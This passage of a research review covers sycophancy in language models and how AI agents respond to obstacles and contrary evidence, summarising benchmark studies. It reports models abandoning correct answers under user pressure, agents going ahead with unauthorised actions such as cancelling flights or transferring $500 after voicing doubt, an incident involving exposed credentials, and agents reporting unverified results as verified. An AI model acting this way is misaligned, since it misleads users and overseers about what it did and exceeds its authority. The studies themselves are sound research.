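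The researchers separated how firmly a model holds its answer from how strongly a suggestion moves it. Firmness is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one:

firmness = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

A model's lead is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability it gives its own answer and the probability it gives the suggested one. A suggestion's influence, called the push, is the amount by which it reduces this lead. The model adopts the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If a model gives its own answer 90% and the suggested one 5%, its lead is 2.9. If the probabilities are 50% and 25%, its lead is 0.7. A suggestion with the same push of 2 in both cases would change only the second answer.

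Later training increased the typical lead of a model's first-choice answer over its second choice by a factor of 2 to 20. The models therefore adopted fewer suggestions, even though suggestions shifted their preferences between answers about as much as before or more. A larger lead makes a model less likely to accept corrections as well as bad advice, so a low rate of answer changes doesn't show good judgement.

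The study found that two kinds of sycophancy arise at different stages of training. Every base model deferred to claims included in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Later training mostly preserved this ranking. But when a base model had already answered and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," it usually kept its answer. Every later version abandoned right answers more often than its base model, even when Yao and colleagues compared answers held equally firmly.

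This habit was already present after fine-tuning on example conversations. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu-3 models and increased it in OLMo-2. The effect was stronger when the user named an alternative answer. When the user said "I think the answer is X" after the model had answered, the later versions switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. OLMo-2 switched on all of the answers it was initially most certain of, while Qwen2.5 switched on only about a quarter of its most certain answers. Qwen2.5's behaviour is closer to humility, since its initial certainty still affected whether it gave way.

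Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, also found that preference training was not the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models at each training stage on three kinds of sycophancy. After fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

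However, Yang and colleagues' base models abandoned right answers far more often than those of Yao and colleagues. On factual questions, they abandoned 59% to 78% of right answers, compared with 51% to 61% after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly persuasive rebuttals, the last with citations, whereas Yao and colleagues used a bare objection. If base models already defer to claims that seem well supported, an argued rebuttal could sway even a model that ignores simple disagreement. Base models also give many incoherent replies in conversation, which makes their scores less reliable.

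Fine-tuning can teach a model to agree with users even if every training example is accurate. One experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems in which the user proposes a correct answer and the model confirms it. The model learned to confirm users' answers even when they were wrong. Training a model to admit errors could similarly teach it to accept any objection if the users in the examples are always right when they object. Self-report fine-tuning reduced this risk by including equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the model was also trained to stand by its correct answers.

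### Rewarding both resistance and acceptance

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, designed training to reward models both for resisting false claims and for accepting true ones. Two small models debated trivia questions, producing several possible replies at each turn. The researchers scored each reply by whether it gave the right answer and by how many right answers followed from it later in the debate, so either behaviour could earn a high score. They used equal numbers of examples of each behaviour for preference training.

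They compared this balanced training with training only to resist or only to accept. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B. The first two columns give trivia accuracy before and after the user says, "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The last column shows how often the model adopted a false claim after a series of arguments for it.

| Training | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge | False claims adopted |
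|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 40.1% | 60.8% |
| Accept only | 65.2% | 55.7% | 85.8% |
| Resist only | 43.9% | 43.5% | 15.1% |
| Balanced | 73.2% | 73.4% | 22.7% |

The resist-only model barely changed when challenged, but training had already made it much less accurate on average, and its accuracy varied widely between training runs. Balanced training kept the original accuracy and removed the loss caused by the challenge. In another test, where half the cases called for resisting a claim and half for accepting one, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%. Training models only to resist or only to accept made them worse at the other task.

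This is better than the joint training in Ma and colleagues' experiments, which often improved one rate but worsened the other. One possible reason is that Ma and colleagues' examples were unbalanced. For Llama-3.1, they had 336 examples of resisting pressure and 875 of updating, whereas Stengel-Eskin and colleagues deliberately used equal numbers. The studies also used different tests, and the persuasive messages in the balanced test came from other models' debates rather than from reference notes. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same models and questions.

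*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) includes a harder test that combines pressure and evidence in one conversation. The user pushes one answer while a supplied text supports another. The paper counts adopting the user's answer as sycophancy and keeping the original answer as stubbornness. But the supplied texts are deliberately false, so a model scored as stubborn may be giving the correct answer.

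Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that their trained models changed an answer mainly when they gave the proposed answer a high probability and their current answer a low one. How confident the other speaker sounded mattered less. The shared-estimate hypothesis would predict this for a well-trained model, but the training rewarded good decisions about when to switch and did not require the models to learn to express doubt.

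## How agents respond when the evidence contradicts them

When a user objects to an answer, the model has to guess whether the user is right. An agent carrying out a task often gets firmer evidence, such as a failed test, a missing file, or a database record showing that an order belongs to someone else. Apologising doesn't fix these problems, so an agent that takes the evidence seriously has to stop, ask or change its plan.

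Some researchers plant an obstacle or a clue in a test, so they know what the agent should do. Others audit the records of failed runs. Almost none of them trained models to express doubt, so most of the evidence is about whether agents act on the problems they notice.

### Tasks that cannot be completed

In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) divide good judgement in an agent into three parts: knowing whether a task can be completed, acting accordingly, and, when challenged, keeping sound judgements and revising unsound ones. They cite OpenAI's account of a 2026 incident in which an agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

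Whether a task is feasible depends on the task and its environment, not on the agent's skill. If a user asks for eleven deleted records and only five ever existed, even an expert at recovering data should report that the request is impossible.

The researchers started from feasible tasks in two existing tests. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, agents work by typing commands into a computer terminal. In the retail part of τ²-bench, they handle customers' requests by looking up and changing orders. For each test, the researchers made 96 blocked tasks of three kinds:

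- Infeasible tasks lack something essential. For example, a customer wants to exchange an item that isn't in the order.
- Ambiguous tasks have conflicting or incomplete requirements, such as changing an item while keeping the order cancellable, when one rules out the other.
- Traps look feasible until the agent reads something during the work, such as a record showing that the order belongs to a different customer.

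The original tasks served as controls, so an agent couldn't score well overall by refusing everything.

Chen and colleagues scored each blocked run on a four-step scale. From lowest to highest, the steps were identifying the real obstacle, not inventing a completed result, formally abandoning the task (on Terminal-Bench, by writing a file called "infeasible.md"), and giving the right reason. Full credit required all four steps, plus evidence that the agent itself had abandoned the task.

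That last condition matters because an agent is a model plus its harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. In one version, the harness could write the file by itself. It did so correctly on 53 of 64 blocked tasks, while the model wrote it on none. Checking only for the file would have given the agent a score of 83%.

With an ordinary harness, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked Terminal-Bench tasks but earned full credit in only 26. The difference of 28 is an upper limit on the number of runs in which the agent recognised the obstacle and carried on anyway, because it also includes any runs in which the agent stopped but gave the wrong reason in its file.

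### Changing the harness instead of the model

Chen and colleagues tried to close this gap without training any weights. In each of eight rounds, GPT-5.5 proposed three modified harnesses, and an automated search kept the best one so far. One version of the search rewarded only full credit on blocked tasks, while another weighted that equally with completing feasible tasks. The table shows results from separate searches on the two tests.

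| Tasks | What the search rewarded | Full credit on blocked tasks | Feasible tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, used for tuning | Blocked tasks only | 45.3% → 93.8% | – |
| Terminal-Bench, used for tuning | Both | 53.1% → 76.6% | 55.8% → 72.1% |
| Retail, used for tuning | Blocked tasks only | 42.2% → 60.9% | – |
| Retail, used for tuning | Both | 40.6% → 51.6% | 40.6% → 62.5% |
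| Retail, held out | Blocked tasks only | 25.0% → 25.0% | 59.4% → 28.1% |

The rise to 93.8% shows that changing only the harness can make a model respond much better to obstacles. Runs in which the agent identified the obstacle but didn't earn full credit fell from 14 to 2. But the search selected the harness by its score on these same tasks, with one run per task, so the figure partly reflects luck and fitting to those tasks. Chen and colleagues have no complete results for the tuned Terminal-Bench harness on new blocked tasks.

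On new tasks, the retail harness tuned only on blocked tasks earned full credit on 8 of 32 blocked tasks, the same as before tuning, while the number of feasible tasks it completed fell from 19 of 32 to 9. The agent didn't wrongly abandon any feasible tasks, so the drop didn't come from refusing too much. It attempted them and failed more often, for reasons the study doesn't establish. The harness tuned for both goals completed 19 feasible tasks and earned full credit on 10 blocked ones, but two extra successes in single runs are too few to count as an improvement.

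Traps, which require an agent to change course partway through a job, remained the hardest kind of obstacle. Under a looser score that ignored the stated reason, the harnesses tuned for both goals succeeded on 4 of 9 traps in Terminal-Bench and 5 of 21 in retail, compared with at least 65% of tasks whose obstacle was visible earlier. On 11 new retail traps, every harness scored zero.

The researchers also asked the agent, in a session separate from its work, how likely it was that each task could be completed. On the held-out retail tasks, the agent's estimates separated feasible from blocked tasks much better with the harness tuned only on blocked tasks, and their AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.86. Yet full credit on the same blocked tasks stayed at 8 of 32. The agent may have judged the tasks differently while working on them. Even so, the result suggests that calibration training for tool-using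 agents, which researchers have so far evaluated by accuracy and stated confidence, could improve what agents say without improving how they act.

### Asking an agent to reconsider

To test the "hold" part of their definition, Chen and colleagues waited until an agent was about to finish and then sent one neutral request to reconsider. They scored the response as

P(right after | wrong before) − P(wrong after | right before)

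An agent that never changes its mind scores 0 (0 − 0), and so does one that reverses every judgement (1 − 1). An agent that corrects all its wrong judgements and keeps all its right ones scores 1.

On the retail tasks, the harness tuned for both goals led the agent to correct 57.9% of its wrong judgements about feasibility and abandon 2.5% of its right ones, for a score of 55.4 percentage points. If 60 of 100 judgements were initially right, the agent, when asked to reconsider, would correct about 23 of the 40 wrong ones and abandon 1 or 2 of the right ones, leaving about 82 right. As with objections from users, the gain would be smaller if more of the initial judgements were right.

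This is a much better balance than most models showed when users objected to their answers, perhaps partly because the agent could look up more records before replying. The request was also neutral and came only once, so the test doesn't show how the agent would respond to an insistent customer.

The Terminal-Bench result looks worse but is hard to interpret. After the challenge, none of the runs that had failed to abandon a blocked task earned full credit, and neither did 13.1% of the runs that had abandoned one. But the researchers applied a stricter standard after the challenge than before it, so an agent that had abandoned the task for the wrong reason and didn't change its answer would count as having gone from right to wrong. The challenge also made the agent wrongly abandon a few feasible tasks, 2 of 86 on Terminal-Bench and 12 of 347 in retail.

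### Acting first and claiming restraint afterwards

Most of these results come from one model, but *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and hold back from the other, which differs in a single detail. In one example, the user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a policy document, but the official registry lists 2025 as the approved version. Language models wrote the environments and tasks. Three human reviewers each rated at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs as well designed.

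The main score counts a pair only if the agent gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Choosing at random scores at most 25% on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. The comparison dates from May 2026 and doesn't include today's leading models.

The models succeeded more often when they should act (80.6% on average) than when they should hold back (59.1%). For a typical model, success on a task it should carry out was nearly unrelated to success on the paired task where it should hold back, with a correlation of about −0.1.

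Conflicting evidence was the hardest of eight kinds of problem, and models got both tasks in a pair right only 28% of the time. They did best when a tool they needed was missing, at 67%. An agent can't follow its plan without the tool, but it can ignore a conflict between two records and still produce something that looks finished.

Liu and colleagues compared the log of the agent's actions with its final message, which a judge model read for signs of refusal. This shows how often words and conduct matched on the tasks where the agent should have held back:

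| What the agent did | What its final message conveyed | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | Refusal or a request for clarification | 59.9% |
| Held back | No refusal | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | No refusal | 19.7% |
| Went ahead | Refusal | 2.6% |

About half the tasks asked only for a report or an analysis, so there was no separate action to withhold and the result depended only on the agent's message. In the other tasks, the agent's message could be inconsistent with its actions. Agents more often stopped without explaining why than acted and then claimed to have held back.

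In the rarer failure, the agent expresses a correct and specific doubt but acts anyway. This is more dangerous, because someone who reads only the message will think the agent was careful. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed in this way in about 10% and 9% of runs on tasks that involved changing something. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also acknowledged that a tool for verifying a payment was missing, then transferred $500 without authorisation.

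Some problems came to light only during the work. When agents failed to hold back in these cases, they had already seen the problem in a tool's output 74% of the time, so searching more would not have helped much. They also showed little sign of weighing the consequences. The judge classified 63% of replies as refusals on tasks that involved changing something and 62% on tasks that only involved providing information, although mistakes on the first kind of task are usually harder to undo.

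### Useful discoveries that agents ignore

An agent can't revise its plan in response to something it doesn't register. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues tested whether agents register useful information by leaving a task's complete solution where the agent was likely to see it. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified (a set of real software bugs), they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and notes, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

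The table gives the range across three models, as a share of all runs.

| Test | Agent saw the solution | Agent opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

On Terminal-Bench, agents used between 46% and 63% of the solutions they saw. On AppWorld, they almost never used them, though calling the command would have completed the task.

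To check whether agents ignored solutions because they suspected a trap or thought using them would be cheating, Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning from runs in which they saw a solution and didn't use it. It found no agent that suspected a trap, and few that said they preferred their own approach. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in its reasoning in 50% of these runs, and mentioned it without planning to look at it in another 45%. Written reasoning may leave out some of what influences a model, so this doesn't rule out reluctance. But when the researchers interrupted the agent just after it came across the solution and asked whether anything it had seen might be relevant, it used the solution in 53% of runs, up from 37%.

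This experiment measures attention more than humility, because a free solution doesn't contradict an agent's beliefs. It still shows how weakly an unexpected observation can affect a plan already under way. With the least reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench, and with the most it used 46%. On AppWorld, extra reasoning made almost no difference.

Engländer and colleagues tried to train agents to respond to surprises by fine-tuning them on three kinds of runs: those that began with curious exploration, those in which files disappeared and came back, and those in which the agent had to recover from disruptive steps. None of the three made agents use the solutions more.

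Ordinary training to succeed at tasks may make the problem worse. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned one version of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks. The AppWorld version completed more AppWorld tasks on the first attempt (44.2%, against 34.5% for the other version) but used the solution in fewer runs (3.7% against 6.3%). They suggest that tools in expert examples nearly always return what the expert expected, so a model trained on those examples gets little practice responding to unexpected results.

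### Beliefs that outlast an observation

Agents may also see evidence without changing what they believe. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, using a text-based simulated household called ALFWorld. An agent might read that there is a knife on the table, then write that it still needs to find one and go looking. The researchers collected 100 such cases from two kinds of agent, one fine-tuned on expert examples and the other trained by reinforcement learning.

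To measure what an agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They compared the model's scores for the next word being "yes" or "no", before the model converts such scores into probabilities. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the situation, so the researchers subtracted the same difference when the model had no history:

belief = (yes − no, with the history) − (yes − no, without it)

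The researchers reversed the sign when the true answer was "no", so a positive value always means a correct belief. Suppose the key is in the box. If "yes" leads "no" by 1 with the history and by 3 without it, the value is −2. The model would answer "yes", but its experience in the household has pushed it towards "no". As a check, they compared the measure with what agents wrote in their next thought. The two agreed in 92% of cases where the thought implied "yes" and 96% where it implied "no".

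Wang and colleagues measured the agent's belief three times. Before the agent acted, its belief was close to neutral. After it had chosen an action, but before it saw the result, it held a strong and wrong belief about what the result would be. Seeing the actual result moved the belief only slightly, and it remained wrong in both kinds of agent. The researchers call this belief inertia. When they kept only the last two turns of the history, 95% of the cases persisted, so the agents weren't simply losing track of a long history.

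When Wang and colleagues added a plain statement of the true situation, both agents formed correct beliefs and succeeded more often. This suggests a different failure from the one in the know-act-hold study, where GPT-5.5 usually identified the obstacle but often didn't follow through. These agents hadn't updated their beliefs to match the evidence, and they acted better once their beliefs were correct. However, the statement may have told them more than the original observation did, which would make the correction look more effective. And because Wang and colleagues selected the 100 cases for this failure, their results can't show how common it is.

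Their remedy, called estimate-verify-update, makes the agent write three things before each action: what it expected its last action to do, whether the observation confirms or contradicts that, and a revised summary of the situation. The table shows how this changed the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar tasks. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms. VirtualHome simulates household chores, and ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments.

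| Training method | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| PPO | 54.4% → 58.2% | 23.2% → 35.2% | 51.6% → 62.7% |
| GRPO | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

Training models to do this worked better than prompting them to. The average gain was 10.4 percentage points with training and 3.3 with prompting alone, though the prompted model, DeepSeek V3.2, was much larger.

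Of the experiments with agents, this one comes closest to training models to express fallibility and then observing how they act. The models learned to write, in effect, "I expected this and saw that", and they completed more tasks. But the training also covered their actions, and the written summary replaced much of the earlier history in the prompt, which could have helped by itself. On ScienceWorld, estimate-verify-update solved 70.8% of unfamiliar tasks, against 64.9% for another method that summarises the history without checking expectations. The checking therefore probably contributes something, although the two methods may differ in other ways. The model also writes its "expectation" after seeing the new observation, so it isn't a true forecast.

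Other systems revise beliefs outside the model. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores what the agent learns about its environment as a list of rules. A new rule can guide the agent's plans only after several independent observations have supported it. A counterexample narrows or suspends the rule, and repeated counterexamples can retire it. On ALFWorld, in a version without a separate memory of past actions, letting the learned rules influence the agent raised its success rate from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4. An agent can evidently make good use of contrary evidence without being trained to talk about its own fallibility.

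### An audit of failed runs

All these experiments use obstacles or procedures that researchers designed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines failures that happened without planted obstacles. It covers 95 failed runs from two public collections, mostly of teams of agents answering questions that required web searches, files or code. For each run, Wang, Wen and colleagues traced the earliest error that led to the failure and looked for evidence against it that appeared before the run ended.

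Evidence contradicting the agents was present in 68 of the 95 runs. In 41 of those, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on as before. Agents acted on it in only 7. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 14 of the 95 runs, an agent voiced uncertainty, such as by writing "please verify", and nobody followed it up.

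The acknowledgements resemble the results of training models to admit errors, which improved their admissions but mostly not their conduct. Noticing a problem also seems insufficient to correct it. In 34 runs, the agents responded to a problem, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the original error, and only 4 removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the agents ended up in the same loop.

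The labels behind these counts come from Claude, a language model that read each run and filled in a form. The researchers have not yet measured whether people would agree with these labels. They did compare Claude's choice of the original error with human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and the two were within one step in 52. Some disagreement is natural because the original error and the decisive mistake are slightly different things. It is also easier to judge that evidence contradicted an error when the reader already knows the run failed.

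Some agents may have had no chance to recover. In about 55% of the 29 runs that used the Magentic-One system, no agent wrote the final answer. In most of those cases, a content filter had cut off the coordinating agent, and the harness then produced an answer.

The researchers began with 20 trial cases chosen to cover a range of lengths, then worked through batches balanced by the amount of text until their budget ran out. They left out seven extremely long runs, and the sample wasn't random. The runs from the larger collection were similar in length to that collection as a whole, but they come from a few systems doing a few kinds of task.

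A more basic limit is that the sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any run in which an agent noticed contrary evidence, corrected itself and succeeded. Suppose that agents meet such evidence in 1,000 runs, act on it in 900 and ignore it in 100. If 10 of the 900 fail and 90 of the 100 fail, agents would have acted on the evidence in 90% of all runs but in only 10% of the failed ones, which is close to the 7 in 68 that Wang and colleagues found.

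The audit can therefore show what goes wrong in failed runs, but not how often agents ignore evidence in general. The 74% figure from AgentAbstain has the same limit because it counts only failures. Its 59.1% figure for holding back when appropriate includes successes, but the researchers chose the problems, and real work may not contain them in the same proportions.
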